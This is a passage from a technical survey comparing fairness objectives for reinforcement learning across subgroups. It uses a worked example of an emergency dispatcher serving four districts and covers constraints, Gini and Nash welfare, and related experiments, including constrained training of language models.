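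To solve the constrained problem, attach a multiplier λ_g ≥ 0 to each floor and form the Lagrangian:

(J_1 + … + J_K)/K + Σ_g λ_g (J_g − c)

For fixed multipliers this is an ordinary weighted objective, in which subgroup g has weight 1/K + λ_g. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual loop. The agent follows the best policy for the current multipliers for a while, and then each multiplier changes according to how its subgroup fared:

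λ_g ← max(0, λ_g − η(J_g − c))

A subgroup's multiplier grows while its return is below its floor and shrinks while its return is above it. A subgroup that stays above its floor ends up with its ordinary weight of 1/K, even if it has the lowest return.

Suppose the city sets a floor of 0.30. Lean gives D 0.50 and Drop gives it 0.10, so following each on half the days gives D 0.30 and yields an overall mean of 0.73125. A multiplier λ on D's floor adds λ times D's margin over 0.30 to each mean, so Lean scores 0.725 + 0.20λ and Drop scores 0.7375 − 0.20λ. The two tie at λ = 0.03125. D's share of the total weight is then 0.28125/1.03125 = 0.273, which is the threshold between Drop and Lean found earlier.

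| Floor | Best policy | Mean | Multiplier on D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Drop | 0.7375 | 0 |
| 0.30 | Lean and Drop, half the days each | 0.73125 | 0.03125 |
| 0.60 | Even and Lean, half the days each | 0.7125 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | None | – | Grows without limit |

The multiplier is also the rate at which the best mean falls as the floor rises. Raising the floor by 0.01 lowers the best mean by 0.0003 when the floor is near 0.30, and by 0.0012 when it is near 0.60.

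### Swinging between two policies

Like the max-min loop in the one-state example, this loop can find the right multiplier without settling on the right policy. Suppose the step size η is 0.1 and the agent always follows one of the three policies. The multiplier starts at 0, so the agent follows Drop. This leaves D 0.20 below its floor, so the multiplier rises to 0.02. After a second round of Drop, the multiplier is 0.04 and Lean becomes the best policy. Lean puts D 0.20 above its floor, so the multiplier returns to 0.02 and the agent goes back to Drop.

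From then on, the two policies alternate. D's average over training approaches 0.30, but at every checkpoint D gets either 0.10 or 0.50. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 0.03125, but the policies still alternate because Drop is best just below that value and Lean is best just above it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which no single checkpoint can meet the requirements unless its policy randomises. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem. A policy that never randomises always goes to the same region from the base, so it never visits the other. No fixed weighting of the rewards can force the agent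 to randomise.

They prove that the agent's behaviour over the whole run still meets every requirement, and that its objective falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The guarantee holds only while the loop keeps running, so they keep it running after training. The agent learns one policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and it continues to update them after deployment. The dispatcher would learn Drop for low multipliers and Lean for higher ones, then switch between them as D's service fell behind or caught up.

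The theorem also assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin. It therefore doesn't apply to a floor of exactly 0.70 for the dispatcher, although Even meets that floor.

### Floors that are too high

D's return never exceeds 0.70, so it misses a floor of 0.75 by at least 0.05 in every round. With a step size of 0.1, D's multiplier grows by at least 0.005 every round, without limit. This does little damage here, because the agent eventually follows Even in about 13 of every 14 rounds and Lean in the rest.

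The flood that cut the road to D is a worse case because it made a floor of 0.30 impossible to meet. The crew could then only follow Drop or camp in D, and camping gave D 0.12 and the other districts 0.15. For about 1,500 rounds, the agent keeps following Drop while D's multiplier climbs to about 30. Then the crew begins to camp in D, and in the long run it does so in about 81% of rounds. D's average return rises from 0.10 to 0.116, while the others fall from 0.95 to just under 0.30.

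Eaton and colleagues limit the multipliers to a total of C. The loop then in effect maximises

mean − C · (largest shortfall below the floor)

With a cap of C = 1, the agent follows Even when the floor is 0.75. After the flood it keeps following Drop, because camping would lower the mean by 0.595 to reduce D's shortfall by 0.02. This cap can also enforce every achievable floor in the original problem, where the multiplier never needs to exceed 0.125. With a cap below 0.03125, the agent would follow Drop even though it could have met a floor of 0.30. Choosing the cap therefore means deciding how much of the mean the city would give up to help a district below its floor.

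A multiplier can rise even when its floor is achievable. An untrained dispatcher answers only 30% of calls on time everywhere, so with a floor of 0.60, all four multipliers rise at first.

### Many overlapping subgroups

With 30 ways of grouping people, there are about a billion intersections, too many to give each its own multiplier. Eaton and colleagues avoid this by treating the problem as a game. In each round, a learner trains on the reweighted reward, and a regulator finds the subgroup furthest below its floor and puts the whole budget C on it. They prove that, for intersections of attributes, the number of rounds a version of this game needs grows with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. Going from 10 groupings to 20 multiplies the intersections by 1,024 but only doubles the logarithm. The result assumes that the learner and the regulator each solve their part well.

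However, a common floor can be unsuitable for intersections. Eaton and colleagues credit a state's reward to every subgroup on its label, and rewards are never negative, so an intersection can't earn more than the broader subgroups that contain it. The floor is therefore hardest to meet for the smallest intersections, and no positive floor can be met for an intersection with no states. Their framework also allows a separate floor for each subgroup, which solves this problem.

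Eaton and colleagues ran their experiment with a simpler variant of the algorithm that has no useful bound on its running time. The agent moves around a network of linked nodes, which fall into three groups by their number of links. Each step earns a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the node's group, and the best-connected group gives the highest reward. Without a floor, the agent goes to one of the best-connected nodes and stays there. Eaton and colleagues then required an average reward of at least 0.04 per step for every group, and the mixture of policies met this floor after a few rounds.

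Based on the reward values, requiring at least 0.04 per step from each group lowers the total from 0.30 to roughly 0.20 at most. Earning 0.04 from the poorest group takes 40% of the agent's time, and earning it from the middle group takes another 20%. The remaining 40% earns 0.12 from the best-connected group. The highest floor that all three groups can meet is about 0.055, which gives a total of about 0.16. In the experiment, total reward also falls as the floor rises, until all groups earn the same. The experiment tests the floors but not how the method handles intersections, because the three groups don't overlap.

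The solution is a mixture of policies, and Eaton and colleagues acknowledge that any one of them may violate a floor badly. They propose counting only shortfalls, max(0, c − J_g), so that a surplus under one policy can't cancel a shortfall under another. But in their formal version J_g is already the average over the mixture, and they note that the change leaves the set of permitted mixtures the same. A mixture of half Lean and half Drop would still pass. Applying the rule to each policy separately would exclude Drop and leave Lean, lowering the mean by 0.00625.

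### Gap limits and levelling down

A gap constraint limits the difference between subgroup returns instead of their level:

|J_i − J_j| ≤ ε for every pair of subgroups i and j

In the original dispatcher problem, a gap limit of 0.10 works well. The best policy follows Lean on a third of days and Even on the rest, which gives D 0.633 and the others 0.733.

Suppose each district has its own crew, and a flood prevents D's crew from answering more than 10% of its calls on time. The other crews could still reach 95%. With a gap limit of 0.20, they have to let their service fall to 30%, which helps nobody in D. Philosophers call this levelling down. A floor of 0.10 would leave the other districts at 95%.

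Floors and gap limits behave differently because their multipliers change subgroup weights in different ways. A floor's multiplier can only add weight to a subgroup. The multiplier μ on the gap between A and D adds μ to D's weight and subtracts μ from A's. A starts with a weight of 0.25, so once μ exceeds 0.25, A's weight becomes negative and the agent scores higher by answering A's calls late.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures in use level down, and that the field doesn't do the measurement or analysis needed to justify this. Levelling down might still be defensible where relative position matters in itself. If two groups compete for the same jobs, for example, extra training for one can harm the other's chances. With a gap limit, the designer also doesn't have to choose an absolute level that may prove impossible to reach.

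Eaton and colleagues prefer the max-min objective, arguing that every subgroup gets a higher return under it than under any policy with equal returns. If some policy gives every subgroup v, the max-min value is at least v, so every subgroup gets at least v under the max-min policy. This proves that each subgroup gets at least as much, but not that it gets more, since Even is both the max-min policy and a policy with equal returns. The argument also requires exact equality. With a permitted gap of 0.10, A gets 0.733, compared with 0.70 under max-min. Both objectives must also use the same returns, so the argument doesn't cover a bank that equalises loans between groups while maximising its own profit.

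Another reply is the "no-harm" principle, which forbids lowering any group's outcome to achieve equality. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) applies it to a group's qualification, such as its ability to repay loans. The paper's method rewards the decision-maker's success, each group's qualification and a small gap between groups, and it guarantees no harm under suitable settings. For the four separate crews, a fixed gap penalty with μ below 0.25 would also prevent such harm, because A's own weight would stay positive. However, the gap may remain above the designer's limit.

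The principle also needs a baseline. Moving from Drop to Even lowers A's return by 0.25, so a city that already uses Drop could never improve D's service without violating the principle.

### Limiting gaps throughout learning

An agent may treat subgroups very unequally while it learns, even if it will eventually treat them equally. In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Satija, Lazaric and colleagues try to keep the gap within its limit in every episode. They start from a policy known to have a gap smaller than the limit, and switch to another policy only when the data show that its gap will also stay within the limit.

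The test is deliberately cautious because it compares the limit with the largest plausible gap. Suppose the limit is 0.20 and a new policy has estimated returns of 0.70 and 0.60, each uncertain by 0.08. The gap could be as large as 0.78 − 0.52 = 0.26, so the agent doesn't use the policy. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.04, the largest plausible gap falls to 0.18 and the agent can use the policy. Satija and colleagues prove that, for problems small enough to store every state in a table, this method avoids all violations with high probability. The average loss per episode from learning also shrinks towards zero.

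They tested the method on simulated lending to two groups with different credit scores. The bank wants repayments, the applicants want loans, and the safe starting policy approves everyone. The agent learned a profitable policy and almost never violated the limit, whether the groups were equally large or one made up 90% of applicants. A method that treated its current estimates as correct lost less profit while learning but violated the limit many times.

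For larger problems, Satija and colleagues used approximate versions without the same guarantee. One experiment used three versions of a simulated running robot: a standard robot, one with feet twice as large, and one with ten times the friction. Ordinary training exceeded a gap limit of 1,000 points of return, while both constrained methods stayed within it over ten runs.

In the other experiment, small and large agents had to navigate a maze with a shortcut that only the small ones could fit through. The starting policy favoured small agents, so the gap between the two groups exceeded the limit at first and fell later. The constrained methods delayed the small agents' learning until the large ones reached the goal consistently.

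Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can penalise the better-off subgroup. It could do little else in the robot and maze experiments, where each subgroup had its own policy and didn't reduce the others' returns. Maximising the mean would therefore, in principle, have given every subgroup its best possible return. In lending, however, a gap limit can get the worse-off group more loans, because the bank's objective differs from the applicants'.

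A small gap on one task also doesn't guarantee a small gap on another. In *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) impose the limit on every task at once. In a small test, two groups swam along a river of seven positions. One task rewarded reaching the far end, and the other rewarded passing the third position. An agent constrained only on the first task kept its gap small there but clearly exceeded the limit on the second.

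Song and colleagues then trained six pairs of simulated robots to run forwards and backwards, with three backward episodes for every forward one. The comparison method applied the gap limit to one task at a time, in alternation. Constraining both tasks together reduced the larger of the two violations in all six pairs, by between 17% and 58%. For the standard runner and the one with large feet, the larger violation fell from 392 to 166. Violations remained substantial. Some pairs, such as an ant and a humanoid, also have no obvious reason to earn equal returns. Song and colleagues report that average returns didn't fall much, but a smaller gap alone doesn't show that the worse-off robot improved.

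### Constrained training of language models

Language-model developers mostly use constraints to protect qualities such as safety or correctness, not subgroups of users, but the mathematics is the same. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, mention two earlier methods from 2023. Moskovitz and colleagues set thresholds for separate parts of a reward model to prevent over-optimisation. Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF maximised a helpfulness reward subject to a limit on a separately learned safety cost.

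The KL penalty makes the multiplier easier to work with than it is for the dispatcher, because each value of the multiplier then has one best policy, given by a formula. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this to reduce the problem to a search for one number, the multiplier.

In the earlier example with pooled annotators and β = 0.1, the model almost never gave the brief answer. Suppose the developer requires 30% of answers to be brief. A multiplier of 0.90 produces 19% brief answers, 0.96 produces 30% and 1.00 produces 39%. The policy changes smoothly with the multiplier, so one fixed value gives the required mixture.

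A real network only approximates that best policy, and training can still oscillate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that a guarantee about the average over training isn't enough when developers deploy the last checkpoint. Its remedy is to update both the policy and the multipliers with added "optimistic" steps, which anticipate the next change.

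With GRPO, standardising the combined reward can also override the multipliers. If every answer in a rollout set earns the same main reward, a constraint with a multiplier of 0.01 counts at full strength. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the reward and each constraint separately, as MO-GRPO does, before applying the multipliers. They acknowledge that this changes the objective. If the multipliers converge, the constraints hold, but the policy may not be the best one that satisfies them.

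The first comparison of the two approaches used a grid where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava or running low on battery at most 1% of the time. When the rewards were combined before standardising, both rates soon fell almost to zero, although the multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the agent took the risk it was allowed, and results varied less across five runs.

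The second test trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes. Training with equal fixed weights increased progress along the route but reduced the share of scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area from 78.9% to 66.1% or less. Girgis and colleagues then required 99% compliance for staying on the drivable area, avoiding collisions and driving in the right direction. Drivable-area compliance rose to 92.8% in test scenes, still below the 99% target.

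For school mathematics problems, they rewarded short answers and set thresholds for correctness and format. The comparison includes Liu and colleagues' method, which uses fixed weights, and a constrained version of PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate returns. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
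| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weights | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined rewards | 73.1% | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate standardisation | 88.7% | 257 |
| Constrained PPO | 89.1% | 328 |

The more accurate methods also produced longer answers, so part of the difference may reflect a different trade-off between accuracy and length. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gives a cleaner comparison because its answers averaged almost the same length under both methods, at 293 tokens with separate standardisation and 297 with fixed weights. It solved 71.2% of problems with separate standardisation, against 62.9% with fixed weights.

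A model can satisfy a constraint on an average and still fail on individual examples. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) gives each training example in supervised fine-tuning its own constraint and multiplier, rather than using one multiplier for an average constraint. An example the model handles badly then gains weight even if the average is satisfactory.

The threshold also needs a clear meaning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains on preference choices with a limit on a learned safety cost. As expected, the multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and then falls. Loosening the limit makes the model more helpful and less harmless, and the paper uses 1.495 because it balances the two well. A limit chosen this way works like a hand-tuned weight. Floors on rewards learned from annotators have the same weakness, because adding 3 to all of one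 subgroup's rewards can lift it over its floor without changing any answers.

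## Other aggregation rules, and all the formulations compared

A floor treats returns just above it and just below it very differently. With a floor of 0.50, a point lost in D counts no more than a point lost in A until D's return falls to 0.50, but no gain elsewhere can offset a loss below that level. Rules between the mean and the minimum are less abrupt. Most let gains elsewhere offset a loss in D at any level, but require larger gains than the mean does.

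### Weights that depend on rank

The generalised Gini function sorts the subgroup returns from lowest to highest, J₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ J₍K₎, and gives the lower ones more weight:

w₁J₍₁₎ + w₂J₍₂₎ + … + w_K J₍K₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_K > 0

The weights add up to 1. When they are nearly equal, the function is close to the mean, and as w₁ approaches 1, it approaches the minimum. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, the function ranks policies as leximin does. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, adapted three standard algorithms to maximise this function.

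With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, Even scores 0.70, Lean 0.68 and Drop 0.61. With the flatter weights 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, Lean scores 0.71, against 0.70 for Even and 0.695 for Drop. (The two equal weights break the strict ordering, but 0.26 and 0.24 would give the same scores.)

Because A, B and C have equal returns in this example, only the first weight matters, and the best policy changes at the same thresholds as with a fixed weight on D (0.273 and 0.333). But the largest Gini weight always goes to the worst-served district. If a closed road made that district A, the weight would move from D to A, so the designer doesn't have to predict which district will do badly.

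Letting the weights depend on which subgroup is worse off also helps with mixed policies. In the one-state example with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), suppose the worse-off subgroup gets weight 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. Always taking the first action scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, always taking the third scores 1, and an even mix of the first two scores 1.5. No fixed weighted sum makes that mix the only best policy.

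Siddique and colleagues justify the function with three requirements. The chosen policy should lie on the Pareto frontier, and swapping two subgroups' returns should not change the score. The score should also improve when some return moves from a better-off subgroup to a worse-off one, provided that the total stays the same and the worse-off subgroup doesn't overtake the other. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle. For example, moving 0.10 from A to D under Lean would raise the first Gini score from 0.68 to 0.69 and leave the mean unchanged.

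Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the minimum fails the first and third requirements because it ignores changes among the better-off subgroups. Leximin fixes this, but it prefers returns of (1, 1, …, 1) to (0, 100, …, 100), which Weng considers debatable. With four subgroups and the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, (0, 100, 100, 100) scores 60 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1.

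The Pigou–Dalton principle doesn't settle the dispatcher's problem, because the crew can't move on-time answers between districts without loss. In going from Lean to Even, the other districts lose 1.5 points for every point that D gains. Whether that is worth it depends on the weights, and any strictly decreasing positive weights satisfy all three requirements.

A policy gradient algorithm can train a policy on this objective by estimating the subgroup returns, sorting them, and multiplying each subgroup's gradient by the weight for its rank. Siddique and colleagues did this with PPO and A2C. They also adapted DQN, which estimates the return that follows each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Their version of DQN applies the Gini function inside the expectation, so it maximises only a lower bound on the intended objective.

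### The worst-off fraction and Lorenz dominance

Another rule averages the m lowest subgroup returns and ignores the rest:

(J₍₁₎ + … + J₍m₎)/m

The parameter is m/K, the fraction of subgroups that the rule counts. The rule is the minimum when m = 1 and the mean when m = K. Applying it to the dispatcher requires the following sums.

| Policy | Lowest | Lowest two | Lowest three | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
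| Even | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.10 | 2.80 |
| Lean | 0.50 | 1.30 | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| Drop | 0.10 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.95 |

The average of the worst two districts is 0.70 under Even, 0.65 under Lean and 0.525 under Drop, so Even wins. Even and Lean tie when the average covers the worst three. Lean wins outright only if the designer also counts part of the fourth district, for instance by averaging over the worst three and a half.

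Averaging the worst few subgroups makes the score depend less on one unlucky estimate than the minimum does. But the other subgroups have zero weight, so the rule can ignore improvements to them even when those improvements harm no one else. For example, using the volunteer crew that can work only in A and B would leave the average of the worst two at 0.70. Siddique and colleagues mention a version of max-min that gives every other subgroup a small positive weight, and the same change would work here.

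A designer without labels can apply the rule to people instead of subgroups. If D contains at least a quarter of the callers, its average service can't be below the average of the worst-served quarter. Raising the worst-served quarter's average therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for D, even if nobody knows who lives there. As with Hashimoto and colleagues' method, this works better using each caller's average over many calls than using single calls.

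Lorenz dominance compares policies on all of these sums at once. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if none of its sums is lower and at least one is higher. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to discard unfair policies before anyone chooses exact weights. A dominated policy also scores lower under every generalised Gini function, because each function multiplies these sums by positive weights and adds the results. Gini weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give each sum a weight of 0.1, so the score is a tenth of the total across the row in the table.

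Lorenz dominance doesn't rule out Drop, because the last sum it compares is the total of all the returns, and Drop's total is the highest. If one policy has a higher mean than every other, no policy can Lorenz-dominate it, however badly the policy with the highest mean treats one subgroup. Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of (8, 0) and (3, 4), neither of which Lorenz-dominates the other.

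If Drop gave A, B and C 0.93 instead of 0.95, its total would be 2.89 and Lean would dominate it. Lorenz dominance therefore excludes neglect that doesn't raise the mean, including some that benefits other subgroups.

To make the test adjustable, Michailidis and colleagues compare

λ · (sorted returns) + (1 − λ) · (sums of the lowest returns)

At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares the lower returns with each other and the higher returns with each other, regardless of which subgroup gets them, so (4, 2) beats (1, 3) because 2 > 1 and 4 > 3. The modified Drop policy would become acceptable again at any λ above about 0.07. A designer should therefore check the returns of the policies that a given λ allows.

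### Weights that depend on the level of service

The alpha-fair family transforms each subgroup return and adds the results:

Σ_g J_g^(1−α)/(1−α) for α ≠ 1, and Σ_g log J_g for α = 1

The parameter α sets how quickly a subgroup's weight grows as its return falls. A small gain for subgroup g counts in proportion to J_g^(−α). At α = 0 every gain counts equally, which gives the mean objective. As α goes to infinity, the ranking of policies approaches the ranking by minimum subgroup return. The square-root welfare measure used earlier corresponds to α = 0.5.

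The case α = 1, called Nash welfare, maximises the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which is the same as maximising their product. The product is 0.240 for Even, 0.256 for Lean and 0.086 for Drop. Among these three policies, Drop is best for α below about 0.10, Lean for α between about 0.10 and 1.73, and Even for larger α.

Under Nash welfare, equal percentage gains count equally. At Drop, a small gain in D counts 9.5 times as much as the same gain in A, because A's return is 9.5 times as high. At α = 2, the factor is 90.

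The Gini weight on D, by contrast, doesn't change as D falls further behind. Suppose A, B and C are at 0.80 and the Gini weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Offsetting a loss of 0.10 in D then takes a gain of 0.067 in each other district, whether D falls from 0.70 to 0.60 or from 0.20 to 0.10. Under Nash welfare, gains of 0.042 each offset the first loss. The second loss halves D's return, and the other returns would each have to exceed 1 to offset it, so no available gain is enough.

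Nash welfare can also favour a mixed policy in the dispatcher example. The best mixture follows Lean on seven days out of eight and Even on the eighth, which gives D 0.525 and each other subgroup 0.7875. If an algorithm weights each subgroup's gradient by 1/J_g, D's share of the total weight at this mixture is 1/3. Even and Lean tie at that weight, so the gradient no longer points towards either one.

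These rules also work in the flood example, where the road to D is cut and max-min selects Camp for a gain of 0.02. Nash welfare is 0.086 for Drop and 0.0004 for Camp, and both sets of Gini weights also rank Drop higher. Camp ranks higher only if α exceeds about 5.2 or the first Gini weight exceeds about 0.976.

Nash welfare works poorly when a subgroup's return is near zero. A policy that gives one subgroup nothing scores zero however well the others do, so two such policies tie. Small estimation errors also matter a lot, since estimating D's return as 0.10 instead of 0.05 doubles the score. The product is meaningless when returns can be negative, as in traffic control, where the reward is usually minus the waiting time.

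### The axiomatic case for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose four axioms for a fair objective and prove that only Nash welfare satisfies them all; the minimum and the generalised Gini function each violate at least one.

A rule must rank pairs of returns by their products if it treats the two subgroups alike, counts gains as improvements, and doesn't depend on the units in which we measure either subgroup's return. For example, it must rate (0.90, 0.20) and (0.60, 0.30) equally. If we multiply the second subgroup's returns by 3, the pairs become (0.90, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.90), which differ only in which subgroup gets which return. We can do the same with any two pairs that have the same product. Because the rule counts gains as improvements, it must also rate pairs with larger products higher.

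A rule that ignores the units is attractive when they are arbitrary, as they are if each subgroup's reward comes from a separately trained reward model. The dispatcher's returns, however, are shares of calls answered on time. When the districts place equally many calls, 0.10 in D is as many on-time answers as 0.10 in A, so someone who values these answers equally has no reason to ignore the units.

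Nash welfare can also be hard to learn. Mandal and Gan prove that its lower bound on regret (the total shortfall from the best policy while the agent is learning) grows exponentially with the number of subgroups.

Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) develop a more general theory in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*. For a general welfare function, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. As with the minimum, whether an action is a mistake depends on the rest of the policy, so it is hard to measure learning by counting the agent's mistakes, a standard method. Instead, their agent either explores or commits to a policy with near-optimal welfare, and they bound the number of exploratory steps.

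Siddique and colleagues found that one policy is best from every starting state if the objective uses long-run average rewards and the agent can always get back to the states that matter. They also put a bound on how much the agent loses by training on discounted rewards instead, and this loss goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

### Choosing the scale

The same rule can pick a different policy if the designer applies it to a different quantity. Suppose the city measures each district's shortfall from its best possible return, which is 0.95 for A, B and C and 0.70 for D. The largest shortfall is 0.25 under Even, 0.20 under Lean and 0.60 under Drop. Minimising the largest shortfall, known as minimax regret, selects Lean, whereas maximising the lowest return selects Even.

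Relative improvement, the rule from the flood example, compares fractions of the largest possible gain. With a starting point of zero, the lowest fraction is 0.74 under Even, 0.71 under Lean and 0.14 under Drop. Even is the best of the three, although mixing Even and Lean does better.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* uses a small regression problem to show how minimax regret can leave a group worse off than at the baseline. One model has to predict outcomes for two groups. The best model for each group alone would lower error from the baseline by 4 units for the first group and 49 for the second. Minimax regret leaves each group 6.25 units short of its best. The second group still gets 87% of its possible improvement, but the first had only 4 units to gain, so its error ends up 2.25 units above the baseline, a relative improvement of −56%. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gives both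 groups 69% of their possible improvement.

The paper also proves that relative improvement never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models. As with the no-harm principle, this guarantees little if the baseline is poor.

Another weakness of both scales is that the best possible returns depend on policies that nobody may want. A's best return is 0.95 only because Drop exists. Without Drop, the best return for A, B and C would be 0.80, and the largest shortfalls would be 0.10 under Even and 0.20 under Lean. Removing Drop, which the rule had rejected, would therefore change the rule's choice from Lean to Even. Relative improvement has the same problem, since its best mixture gives D 0.57 with Drop available and 0.64 without it. Removing Drop doesn't change the products under Nash welfare.

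Nash welfare instead depends on where zero is set. If the city multiplies the gains over the untrained agent, which answered 30% of calls on time everywhere, Even now wins with 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, against 0.5³ × 0.2 = 0.0250 for Lean. Drop leaves D below its starting point, so a rule based on gains excludes it.

The next table shows which objectives keep the same ranking of policies when one subgroup's measurements change.

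| Objective | Add a constant to its returns | Change its units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Same ranking | Ranking may change |
| Minimum or generalised Gini | Ranking may change | Ranking may change |
| Nash welfare of raw returns | Ranking may change | Same ranking |
| Largest shortfall | Same ranking | Ranking may change |
| Nash welfare of gains over a baseline | Same ranking | Same ranking |
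| Lowest relative improvement | Same ranking | Same ranking |

For rewards learned from annotators' choices, both the constant and the units are uncertain, so only the formulations in the last two rows are safe. In the earlier example with brief, medium and detailed answers, adding 3 to the brevity subgroup's rewards makes both raw Nash welfare and max-min switch from medium to detailed answers.

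### Every formulation on the dispatcher

The next table applies each objective to Even, Lean and Drop, without mixtures. Higher scores are better except in the row for the largest shortfall. For α = 2, the score is the harmonic mean, which ranks policies the same way as the alpha-fair formula.

| Objective | Even | Lean | Drop | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.7375 | Drop |
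| Population-weighted mean, D has 10% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.865 | Drop |
| Mean with a floor of 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.725 | Excluded | Lean |
| Mean with a gap limit of 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.725 | Excluded | Lean |
| Gini, 0.3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.695 | Lean |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | 0.240 | 0.256 | 0.086 | Lean |
| Largest shortfall | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Lean |
| Alpha-fair, α = 2 | 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.304 | Even |
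| Gini, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 | Even |
| Average of the worst two | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.525 | Even |
| Lowest relative improvement | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.14 | Even |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Even |

Only the two means select Drop. The choice between Lean and Even depends as much on the parameter as on the type of rule, since the Gini function and the alpha-fair family can each select either one.

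Considering a specific trade may make it easier to choose a parameter. Suppose the crew follows Even, and the city asks how high the returns in A, B and C must be to justify lowering D from 0.70 to 0.50. The mean requires 0.767 in each, Nash welfare 0.783, α = 2 0.808, and the steeper Gini weights 0.833. The average of the worst two requires 0.90, and no return would be high enough under the minimum. A city that would accept the trade at 0.80 but not at 0.77 could use Nash welfare.

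### Side-by-side experiments

Weng reported an early comparison on simulated traffic signals at a junction with eight lanes. DQN trained on the average over all lanes produced a mean wait of 420.72 time steps, and a version trained on the generalised Gini function produced 427.05. Over 20 runs, the Gini version made waits much more even across lanes while raising the average by only 1.5%.

Siddique and colleagues extended the comparison to three simulated tasks: managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling a four-way junction, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers in a data centre. Each Gini weight was half the previous one, so the worst-off of the four roads had a weight of 0.53. They ran the first two tasks 50 times each and the data-centre task 20 times.

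Ordinary training gave a better average in all three tasks, and Gini training gave more equal results. In the conservation task, Gini training also raised the density of the scarcer species with every algorithm, so the greater equality didn't come only from lowering the density of the other species. The Gini version of DQN did well in the conservation task but did worse than the other two Gini algorithms on traffic. Siddique and colleagues suggest that this is because DQN can't learn to randomise, which a fair policy may require when the agent sees only part of the traffic.

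Park and colleagues also tested their max-min method on a conservation task with otters and their prey, comparing it with the same two methods as in the maze. The last two columns below are calculated from the returns.

| Training objective | Otters | Prey | Mean | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 4 | 87 | 45.5 | 348 |
| Expected minimum | 22 | 29 | 25.5 | 638 |
| Minimum of expected returns | 27 | 38 | 32.5 | 1,026 |

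Here max-min training raised the lowest return from 4 to 27, but the mean fell by 29%, a much larger drop than in Weng's traffic test. The expected-minimum method did worse than max-min for both species, so its lower mean wasn't a result of protecting the otters.

The conservation figures also show that a fairness rule can be too weak to prevent neglect. If each Gini weight is half the previous one, the worse-off species gets a weight of 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. The policy trained on the mean, which leaves the otters at 4, then scores 31.7, while the max-min policy scores 30.7. The max-min policy scores higher only if the weight on the worse-off species exceeds 0.68. Nash welfare ranks the max-min policy higher by a wide margin.

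In Park and colleagues' traffic test, four times as many cars arrived from the north and south as from the east and west. Returns were negative waiting times, averaged over five runs. The worst road's return was −2,397 when training used the mean, −1,837 with the expected-minimum method and −1,455 with max-min. The max-min method learned weights of 0.43 for the north, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west.

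We can roughly estimate the mean returns from the standard deviation across the four roads, which was 937 with training on the mean and 175 with max-min. If the two busy roads did about equally badly and the two quiet ones about equally well, the mean is one standard deviation above the lowest return. This gives about −1,460 with training on the mean and −1,280 with max-min. Max-min would then have had the higher mean even though the other agent was trained to maximize it, which suggests that the other agent hadn't finished learning. Without the assumption about pairs of roads, however, either method could have had the higher mean.

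The max-min agent also used a different learning algorithm from the agent trained on the mean, which may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues therefore ran their own algorithm with the weights fixed and equal. The gap between busy and quiet roads grew, much as it had with training on the mean, so the changing weights contributed to the improvement.

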